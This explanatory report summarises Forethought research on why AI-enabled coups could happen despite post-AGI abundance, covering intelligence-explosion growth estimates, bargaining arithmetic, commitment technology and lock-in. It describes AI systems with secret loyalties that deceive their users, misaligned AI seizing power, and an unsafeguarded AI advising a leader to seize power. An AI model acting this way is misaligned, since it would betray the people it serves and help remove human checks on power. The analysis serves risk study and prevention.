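# Why Forethought researchers think power grabs could persist after AGI despite abundance

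## The two papers and the future they assume

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for very rapid change driven by artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2025 it published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, and in April *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Both papers deal with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do almost all the cognitive work that people can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AGI could bring unprecedented wealth. All five authors think it could also let a very small group take control of one or more countries. Together, these views raise the question of why anyone would still want to seize power if AGI made everyone rich.

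Neither paper is mainly about that puzzle. MacAskill and Moorhouse survey a long list of "grand challenges", from bioweapons to the rights of digital beings. They discuss abundance in one short passage near the end of the list, where they suggest that great wealth could encourage cooperation. They give their reasons for expecting power grabs anyway in other passages, on automated armies, concentrated ownership and claims to resources in space. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a coup could succeed but say little about what its leader would want. They treat money mainly as a means to power, and count AI that can generate trillions of dollars in revenue and investment among the things that would make a plotter strong.

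In this report, a power grab is an attempt, by force or other means, to gain control over others that they have not agreed to and cannot easily reverse. One kind is an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize a state. A company that permanently corners a vital resource has also made a power grab, even if it used no force.

The two papers also assume somewhat different levels of AI capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a threshold for AGI from earlier work, which is performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Davidson and colleagues assume a more capable AI that beats the top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and can run robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Rapid growth could therefore begin some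 time before AI is capable enough for their coup scenarios.

### A century of progress in a decade

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in total AI capability, driven partly by AI doing AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for one by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort informally, as the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. It grows because the computing power available for running AI models increases about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. As an example of falling costs, they cite a drop in the price per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. Combined, the two trends increase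 the population of AI workers about 25-fold a year. That is growth of 2,400%, compared with 4% for humans, so they conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort.

A quantity growing at that rate can still make no difference while it is tiny, so the argument depends on parity, the point at which AI research effort matches the human total. In March 2025 the two authors thought parity likely within two decades and fairly likely within one or two. They picture a starting AI population equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers. Growing 25-fold a year, it would match the world's ten million or so working researchers in about seventeen months and a population of eight billion about two years later. They regard 25-fold as an underestimate, since it assumes that every gain goes into extra copies and none into smarter ones.

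More research effort does not bring progress in proportion. The authors use a model from growth economics with two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another. In the usual form of such a model, technology *A* improves at a yearly rate proportional to *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). *R* is research effort, a λ below 1 stands for the duplication, and a positive β stands for the growing difficulty. On their calculation, a century of progress at recent rates would fit into ten years only if total research effort rose at least 600-fold over the decade, which is nearly one doubling a year. (That 600 is a different quantity from the ratio of growth rates above. The two happen to coincide.)

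They then compare this requirement with what AI might supply in the ten years after parity.

| Growth in the decade after parity | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort in total | 10 million-fold (5x a year) | 100 trillion-fold (25x a year) |

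Even the conservative case clears the bar by a wide margin, and in the model it yields over three hundred years' worth of progress.

The aggressive case includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, the better AI improves it further, and capabilities keep rising without more chips. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research input yields at least a doubling of performance, over many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successor, but that successor achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, the initial burst of progress soon slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse use estimates from several areas of software to put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. The projected century of progress in a decade does not depend on this loop, because the conservative case leaves it out.

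### From ideas to factories

Ideas create wealth only when someone builds something with them. In the past, manufacturers who kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers, which limited growth. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots with little human labour. Robots would extract materials and build more robots, power plants and chip factories, and the new chips would run more AI.

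Growth would start fairly slowly. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", so human workers would have to build the first good ones, perhaps directed by AI managers. After that, they think output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how fast factories and robots are made today. They also think doublings in days or weeks are physically possible, judging by living things that copy themselves. They estimate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could support a hundredfold rise in world energy consumption, so energy would not stop growth early.

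### What could slow it down

Much research involves slow physical work, such as growing cells, running drug trials and building pilot plants. If AI multiplies the thinking while laboratories and equipment stay roughly the same, each extra unit of thought adds less. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would make progress slower than their simple model implies, but they have several replies. Overall progress is an average across fields, so advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could sustain it even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Cognitive labour would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of researcher-years to designing the most informative experiments and learning as much as possible from the data. People would also invest in more equipment, and later in robots to operate it. And AI researchers could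 be expert in many fields at once, or work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

To allow for the remaining drag, the authors round the required rise in research effort up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold. The ten million-fold growth of their conservative case still exceeds that a thousand times over. (A later passage gives the lower end of their range as ten billion-fold, which does not match their own table, but the argument survives on the smaller number.)

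The weak spot is the tenfold allowance, which the researchers assume rather than derive. If experiments limit progress, adding more thought achieves little, however much is added. The reply about averages also helps less with wealth than with progress in general, because a century of mathematics in ten years, though astonishing, would not by itself build any houses.

Slow institutions are a different kind of obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that in 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. They expect technology to outpace institutions and decisions to get worse. In their thought experiment, history runs at ten times its actual speed and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. This addresses the worry that institutions will cope badly,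 but only partly addresses the possibility that they will hold growth back. They grant that countries could regulate away some of the gains, and their forecast assumes no collective agreement to slow AI down.

### How rich is rich

Abundance means material wealth far above today's, and shared abundance means that most people receive it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. In a footnote, they assume growth of 1% a year and mistakenly give the result as "270% growth". A hundred years of 1% growth would bring incomes to about 2.7 times their starting level, which is a rise of 170%. If that rise happened in ten years, incomes would grow by a little over 10% a year.

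Even such a decade would not give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy", which the authors say AI could provide. That would take the industrial explosion, which could give each person thousands of AI and robot assistants. So the future in which power grabs are hardest to explain is also the one that requires the most to go right: capable AI, then fast science, then robots that build robots. The authors also warn that the gains could end up in a few hands, because once human labour earns little, most income goes to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it.

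### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

In early 2025 the claim that AI would speed up its own development was mostly a forecast. By late 2026 some evidence was available, and the companies gave conflicting accounts.

In September 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude, the company's own model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put that figure in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. The figure also measures who does the work, and a company can hand over a quarter of its research to AI without moving any faster.

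After an eleven-week investigation, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica adds that the estimated speed-up drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*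 (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A sceptic would most want to examine those bottlenecks. METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration.

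Google reached a different result about its own work. In *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", adding that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Then on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to a faster launch schedule. Both accounts could be true if AI helps at many points without shortening the whole path from one model to the next, though the faster schedule is harder to reconcile with that explanation. A formal safety report deserves more weight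 than an interview, but the interview is more recent.

So the premise has held up reasonably well at one company and is in doubt at another. A doubled pace is still far from a self-sustaining loop, in which each gain leads to another at least as large, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot establish that such a loop exists. More data may not settle the matter in time. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 study from a security research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

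## Does abundance remove the motive to seize power?

If AI can make everyone rich, people should have less reason to fight over wealth, and perhaps less reason to seize power. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, makes this argument at length in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

### The case for sharing

Drexler begins with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. He then assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of wealth is worth less to its owner than the one before. He models this with a logarithm, which makes every doubling worth the same, so a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. Diminishing returns don't end the conflict while the total stays fixed, because the two actors still want opposite things.

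Growth in the total reduces the conflict. After a 50% expansion both actors can gain, but Drexler thinks each would still have a strong incentive to grab 90%. After a thousandfold expansion, he argues, that incentive is small compared with the gain from sharing. An actor who holds half of today's total would become 1,000 times richer with half of the new one, and 1,800 times richer with 90% of it. On the logarithmic scale, the gain from keeping half of the larger total is nearly twelve times the further gain from moving from half to 90%, whereas after a 50% expansion it is the smaller of the two. Drexler puts normal world growth at about 3.5% a year. At that rate a thousandfold expansion would take two centuries, so no government has ever had to consider one.

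Conflict is also risky. An actor who tries to take nearly everything provokes opposition and may lose, or may start a war that leaves little to divide. A proposal that looks fair attracts support. Drexler adds that people can fully satisfy some of their wants, and that many people can use the same information without using it up.

Drexler's argument requires that leaders understand the prospect in advance and face it as, in effect, a single decision. The second condition matters because, under a plain logarithmic utility function, doubling one's wealth is worth the same at every level of wealth. Drexler observes that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million, so his argument depends on how the choice looks from the starting point.

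MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly in a passage of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on "radical shared abundance". If decision-makers knew how much a well-managed intelligence explosion would yield, they might care more about managing it well and less about securing a slightly larger slice. A footnote applies this to the United States and China. They expect the two countries to compete by default for a greater share of the world's resources, perhaps through sabotage, or even for power over the whole world. But a smaller share of an enormous total could be more than either country should expect to get by winning. They limit this claim to cases where cooperation is what leads to abundance.

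The two authors also cite evidence that wealth has made societies safer. They cite Erik Gartzke's article "The Capitalist Peace" for the claim that rising incomes make war less likely. They also quote Carles Boix, who in 2003 called the correlation between democracy and economic development "the strongest empirical generalization we have in ...". They explain the evidence partly by risk aversion. As people get richer, they will give up a growing share of their wealth to avoid a catastrophic loss, and they will pay much more to stay alive.

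This evidence is real but hard to apply to a world with AGI. Countries have mostly grown rich through economies that needed large, skilled workforces, and AI could remove that need. Even if people in a society are cautious on average, the one person who might lead a coup may not be. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could weaken ordinary people's bargaining power, accepts that abundance would soften competition but argues that rivalry and greed have no "intrinsic stopping point". It points out that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply in recent years although the world has never been richer. One counterexample does not disprove the long-run pattern, but it suggests that the pattern is loose.

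### When a larger total deters a fight

Neither Drexler nor the Forethought authors calculate how strongly abundance would deter a power grab, so the following arithmetic is an independent illustration. An actor can share the total equally with a rival, or fight. If it wins, it takes 90%, and if it loses, it keeps 10%. Call the total *T* and the chance of winning *p*. For an actor with logarithmic returns, fighting is exactly as good as sharing when

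*p* × ln(0.9*T*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(0.1*T*) = ln(0.5*T*)

The total cancels out, which leaves *p* = ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%. The actor would therefore need the same odds to fight over a village as over a galaxy. Diminishing returns make the actor cautious, but greater abundance doesn't make it more cautious.

The result changes if losing a fight also destroys the expansion. Suppose today's total is 1 and the expanded total is 1,000. Sharing gives the actor 500 and winning gives it 900, while losing leaves it with 0.5, half of today's total. The actor now needs a 92% chance of winning to prefer fighting. An actor who values resources linearly, so that each additional unit counts equally, needs only 56%.

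| How the actor values resources | Chance needed if the loser keeps 10% | Chance needed if losing also forfeits the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 50% | 56% |
| Logarithmically | 73% | 92% |
| With faster-diminishing returns (risk aversion of 1.4) | 81% | 99% |

The bottom row uses the index of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how quickly returns diminish. The index is 0 for linear value and 1 for logarithmic value. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a value of 1.4.

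Abundance therefore deters mainly when a fight would endanger the expansion and each further gain is worth less to the fighter. A nuclear war between the United States and China would clearly endanger the expansion, but a quiet coup inside one country might not. If the plotters already run the AI systems, the factories can keep working whoever ends up in charge, and the lower thresholds apply. Failed plotters often fare worse than in the example, since they may go to prison or die. Abundance could discourage plotters by giving them a longer and richer life to lose.

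The example also shows why Drexler's argument depends on leaders facing a single decision. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If an actor with logarithmic returns considers only the next doubling, and losing would leave it with half of the present total, it would fight with a 54% chance of winning. Drexler's argument may therefore never fully persuade leaders who experience abundance one year at a time.

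### Agreeing before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument about timing on the fact that the chance of winning changes as a race goes on. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine the United States and China making a binding agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows who will hold power after the intelligence explosion. The agreement would require whichever country first built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both countries should want to sign because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

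An actor with diminishing returns to resources would prefer a guaranteed 20% of them to a 20% chance of taking everything, often by a wide margin. If the loser of the race would keep 1%, an actor with logarithmic returns would value the gamble no more than a guaranteed 2.5%. An actor with linear values would value a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything equally, so a deal to share would have to offer something more, such as a lower risk of war.

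The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will do more to keep and extend their power. Forethought's paper on coups also argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards now, while it is still unclear who stands to gain.

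MacAskill and Moorhouse write that once superintelligence exists, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power. Later in the paper, though, they say that sharing should be strongly in the leading country's interest, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The two statements are consistent if they describe different times. A leader with an 80% chance of winning has a reason to share because it could still lose. Once it is certain to win, it is choosing between 80% of the pie and all of it, and even an actor with steeply diminishing returns prefers all of it. The leader therefore has to make a binding commitment to share while the outcome is still uncertain, and its rival has to believe that the commitment will hold after the leader wins.

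The claim that the winner has no incentive to share is slightly too strong. On a logarithmic scale, going from 80% to 100% is worth only about a third as much as a doubling, so a winner with modest scruples might keep its word. But a rival could hardly rely on those scruples for its survival. Sharing wealth is also easier than sharing control, since a winner could hand over a fifth of the world's output every year and still command every army.

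Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares these deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house. Similarly, as long as neither the United States nor China knows which of them would end up more powerful, both should prefer to share at least some future power or resources.

### Could AI make the promise hold?

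A promise to share does little unless the other side can rely on it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a credible American commitment "a hard ask". The United States would have to promise to share power and benefits and to protect China's sovereignty, and China would need a way to check compliance, such as tracking computing power or AI researchers. In return, China might let the United States go through the software part of the intelligence explosion alone. China's leaders would accept a fairly good outcome to avoid the risk that a victorious America would dismantle the Communist Party.

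Advanced AI might supply the missing trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "commitment technology", which would let people or states bind themselves irreversibly. Two countries could build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, or rely on "treaty bots" made by a third party to enforce it. The paper uses biological weapons to illustrate what states lose without such tools. All major countries would probably prefer that nobody develop these weapons, but such an agreement is very hard to verify and enforce. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which societies prepare for these deals before the intelligence explosion, with AI tools for arbitration, institutional commitments to honour agreements and perhaps legal precedents.

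Timing is again the difficulty, because coordination technology has to work, and both sides have to trust it, before either side has won. The country with the best AI would probably also have the best treaty software, and its rival would have good reason to suspect a hidden flaw. The Intelligence Curse gives a related reason for scepticism, which is that AI will probably replace human labour before new coordination technology and the institutions to use it are ready.

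Commitment technology could also make threats more credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a country could irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, even if doing so would hurt it too. That might deter aggression, but an extortionist could use the same technology to commit to doing terrible damage unless others gave in. In *Better Futures* they doubt that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented the most harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable. So binding commitments could support a power-sharing deal or help someone extract power from everyone else, depending on who makes them first.

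### Motives that wealth does not satisfy

Some people want power for reasons other than getting resources, the only motive considered so far. They want relative power, meaning the ability to do more than their rivals, however rich everyone is. Abundance cannot give everyone more relative power, because one actor gains it only when another loses it. If every country becomes a thousand times richer and spends the same share of its wealth on its army as before, the military balance does not change.

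Status is the mildest motive, and on its own a fairly weak reason for a coup, because people can be ahead of others without controlling them. Drexler concedes that people who value their rank will be harder to satisfy, but argues that great wealth helps somewhat, because a few people could stay far ahead while everyone lived well. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

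The desire to command others is more dangerous, and Drexler has less of an answer to it. He says that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". It is also the motive that Forethought researchers assert most directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people simply want more of various things, "including their own power". In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Davidson says more bluntly that very many people want more power, that many of them will by default have a lot of control over AI, and that anyone who seized control would hang on to it. He contrasts this with engineered pandemics, which few people would want to unleash because few want to see everyone die.

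MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than most to have traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. He also expects new technology to allow indefinite lifespans, which would let rulers enjoy their position for far longer and make self-interest a sufficient reason to protect it. These researchers rely largely on common sense and do not measure how common the desire for power is, or how much of it survives once a person is rich. However, the desire does not have to be widespread for their argument to hold, since one head of state or company chief in the right position could be enough.

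Other people may always want more resources because of what they value. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe such a person with the formula *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*. Here *x* is ordinary personal goods, whose value *f*(*x*) rises more slowly as the person gets more of them, and *y* is something the person values equally for each extra unit. Poor people spend mostly on *x*, but once they are rich enough, they spend almost every extra unit of resources on *y*. MacAskill and Moorhouse introduce the formula as a reason to hope that very rich people will become generous, with *y* as the good of others. They then point out that *y* could equally be blissful copies of oneself, galaxies to own like collector's items, shrines to one's own image or the triumph of an ideology.

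This weakens the basis of the case for sharing, because abundance would push such people from diminishing returns towards linear ones. In the worked example, they would move from the 92% threshold towards 56%. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a deal made now could satisfy these people with fairly few resources by covering their ordinary wants, but once they are very rich, only more resources would satisfy them. They also estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth might earn, and probably reinvest most of the rest. The very rich evidently go on accumulating long after their personal needs are met, though reinvesting profits is very different from staging a coup.

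Fear can give even an actor who wants only to be safe a motive to seize power. In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a nuclear-armed state that develops truly effective missile defence and can then strike first without fear of retaliation. If it expected its rivals to develop the same defences, a leading power might feel pressure to attack before it lost its advantage. In the related Thucydides' Trap, a leading power may go to war with a rising one to avoid being overtaken. According to a footnote, the weaker side could also strike first. If the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to prevent this while it still could.

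MacAskill and Moorhouse present these dangers as causes of war, not as reasons for coups or as a reply to the argument from abundance. But someone who fears a rival's takeover could easily decide to attempt one first, and rapid growth makes that fear worse because a balance of power that once shifted over decades could shift within a few years.

Drexler's answer is that defence can be made stable even when resources are very unequal, so one actor's wealth need not threaten another's security. If he is right, a cautious government could let its rival grow richer without preparing for war. But he doesn't argue for this claim, and he says the subject needs further study. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt it. Drone swarms currently cost much less to build and operate than to defend against. They also give the example of a missile shield, which makes a first strike safer for whoever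 completes it first. Even if the world could eventually reach a stable balance, it would first have to get through a period when only one side had the shield.

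## Seizing and keeping power without human supporters

Forethought's paper on coups is mainly about how someone could seize power, rather than why they would want it. It argues that rulers have always depended on large numbers of other people, and that advanced AI could end this dependence.

### What rulers need other people for

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official did dismiss him, but the outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

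In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain military coups. Few soldiers want to fight others from their own country, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, and a small part of an army can succeed if the rest stands aside. Plotters who take power may still lose it later. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because much of society had turned against it and it could not run the country well without those people. Rulers with powerful enough AI might be able to replace people who turn against them.

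Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader still has to hold a coalition together by offering justifications its members can accept.

### Three risk factors

An AI workforce has *singular loyalty* if it obeys one person or a small group ahead of the law or the institution it serves. A head of state could seek such loyalty openly by arguing that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and might succeed during a war or an emergency. Davidson thinks the framers of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but he is not confident that its text would rule out such an army.

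AI with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its users or its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are most likely to try to give AI such a loyalty. In early 2025 AI could deceive people only in basic ways that were easy to discover, so the danger comes from much more advanced systems. Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought leaves open whether they will keep up with AI's ability to deceive.

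*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use AI that far surpasses everyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand.

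Each risk factor can make the others worse. A president with exclusive access would get the best advice on how to push loyal AI into the army and the civil service. A CEO with exclusive access would have better AI than the auditors checking the company's models. As loyal AI replaced employees, fewer people would be left to object when a leader kept the best models for themselves.

Forethought describes several routes from these conditions to a coup. A leader could command an automated army whose rules do not clearly put the law above the leader's orders, or could gain control of its systems through secret loyalties or hacking. Someone with exclusive access and automated factories might build a separate force before the state could react. Older kinds of coup would also become easier, because AI could help an elected leader outmanoeuvre opponents or help a group of officers convince the army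 that they had already won. Davidson thinks a company would face greater technical obstacles than a president, since a real military would use hundreds of different AI systems and have its own security staff. A president could act openly and claim legal authority at every step.

### Opportunity as well as motive

These changes affect people's chances of success without changing what they want. In the earlier example, an actor with logarithmic returns needed a 73% chance of winning for fighting to be better than sharing, or 92% if losing also meant forfeiting the expansion. Abundance can raise this threshold, but AI can also raise a plotter's chance of winning.

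Suppose a plot needs the help of ten groups of people, each 90% likely to go along, independently of the others. The plot then has about a 35% chance of success. If AI replaces eight of the groups and never fails, the chance rises to 81%. That is enough for the plotter with the 73% threshold but not for the one with the 92% threshold. Real supporters watch one another, as Singh's account implies, and AI can fail, so the actual figures would differ. But someone who needs fewer people generally has fewer chances of being refused or exposed.

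Forethought says people might try to seize power out of personal ambition, ideology or the belief that disaster will follow if somebody else is in charge, but it makes no claim about how many would try. In the scenarios it finds most plausible, the person starts out seeking much more moderate power. It also suggests that many would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. In one footnote, a leader considers a coup only after an AI without safeguards points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's goals.

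This matters for the argument from abundance because a rich, contented leader who would never have spent years plotting might still take an easy opportunity to seize power. The paper gives no evidence for how common such opportunists are, but the idea is plausible and explains the paper's focus on removing opportunities.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Abundance could also make a takeover easier by weakening the public. In some resource-rich countries, the government gets its money from oil or minerals instead of taxes and becomes less accountable to citizens, a problem known as the "resource curse". Forethought expects AI revenue to have a similar effect. About half of the world's economic output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, a government could raise its money from a few AI companies, and its leaders would lose an economic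 reason to keep citizens prosperous. Strikes would also lose their force, since AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Norway is an obvious counterexample to the resource curse. It was already a prosperous democracy when it found oil, and it stayed democratic as it became much richer. Countries that fit the resource curse better, such as Nigeria, had weaker institutions when the money arrived. The leading AI companies are in the United States, which is also rich and democratic, so Norway may be the closer comparison. Norwegians also had less to gain from a coup as their material wants came closer to being met.

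But Norway is a single case, and oil has never made up close to its whole economy. Norwegians still did most of the country's work, paid taxes and served in its army, so their government depended on them in all the ways that AI could end. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, but much weaker evidence that one would survive its citizens losing their economic and military importance. Those citizens might still receive generous payments, but they would have little power to insist on them.

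### Why such a regime could last

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime, that becomes extremely hard to change. Forethought argues that a coup could lead to lock-in because, after taking power, the new ruler could keep replacing people, including the allies who made the coup possible, with AI. Many dictators have been overthrown by members of their own circle, which a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would no longer need.

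Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue more generally in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift partly because each generation has to teach its rules to the next, which may misunderstand or reject them. A regime could store an AI model exactly, keep copies in many places and check every later system against the original.

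Surveillance would help such a regime find opponents before they could organise. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers in full, perhaps selectively against critics. Economic failure might not bring the regime down either. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a dictatorship could keep the efficiency of free markets while AI loyal to one person made the important decisions, though he says he has not thought much about whether this would work.

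*AGI and Lock-in* mostly covers whether such an outcome is feasible and leaves open how likely it is. In the Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”*, an earlier proponent of the idea names lock-in as one of the weakest points in an argument that this century is unusually important. The proponent calls their own previous treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it drew on informal notes by the physicist Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which came later, is far more thorough, but nobody has yet run an institution in this way for even a decade.

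Several things could still break such a regime. If it controlled only one country, foreign rivals could intervene, although Forethought notes that treaties of non-interference might become locked in. A country far enough ahead in AI might also subdue its rivals. Inside the regime, the ruler could have a change of heart or die without a clear successor. The AI might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers had not intended, and turn on the ruler. Even obedient AI would eventually meet situations that its instructions did not cover, and copying ambiguous instructions perfectly would not clarify them. A lasting dictatorship therefore depends on very reliable control of AI, which researchers have not achieved.

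### Is access to the best AI becoming concentrated?

In April 2025, only a few organisations could develop the most advanced AI. Forethought thought that rising costs, government centralisation or AI that speeds up AI research could concentrate access further. It also warned that leaders might cite security to justify keeping the best models for themselves.

Some events of 2026 fit this forecast. In April Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. On 5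 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The Mythos release is weaker evidence of a dangerous concentration of power than it first appears. Forethought itself recommends giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and Anthropic did roughly that. In June, after about two months of restricted access to Mythos, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards.

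Competition also remained strong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated in early December that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October. Open-weight models are presumably further behind the models that companies keep for themselves.

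A lead of a few months could matter much more if progress speeds up. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a project three months ahead would have about 2.2 times the research effort of its rival, and a project seven months ahead about 6.5 times. Forethought expects that one project's AI could eventually contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the computing power to run millions of copies.

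No single project dominated AI in late 2026, so the most dangerous form of concentration had not occurred. But Forethought expected the leader's advantage to grow fastest after AI surpassed human experts at AI research, and the evidence from 2026 is not enough to determine what happens then. Outsiders can also learn little from it about who inside each company can use the strongest models, or with what safeguards.

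### The odds of a coup and the danger of AI takeover

In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He gives AI takeover, in which misaligned AI itself seizes power, roughly the same probability. He expects a few companies to develop superintelligent AI, with few effective checks on their leaders, and thinks those leaders will probably want somewhat more power. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work.

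Davidson roughly estimates a 16% chance of a coup by multiplying the probabilities of two uncertain steps, 40% each. He adds that the total should perhaps be higher because a coup could come from either a company or a government. He doesn't say what period the estimate covers. Small changes to his assumptions would change it a lot, so it is best read as a sign that he takes the risk very seriously. He thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at much greater risk.

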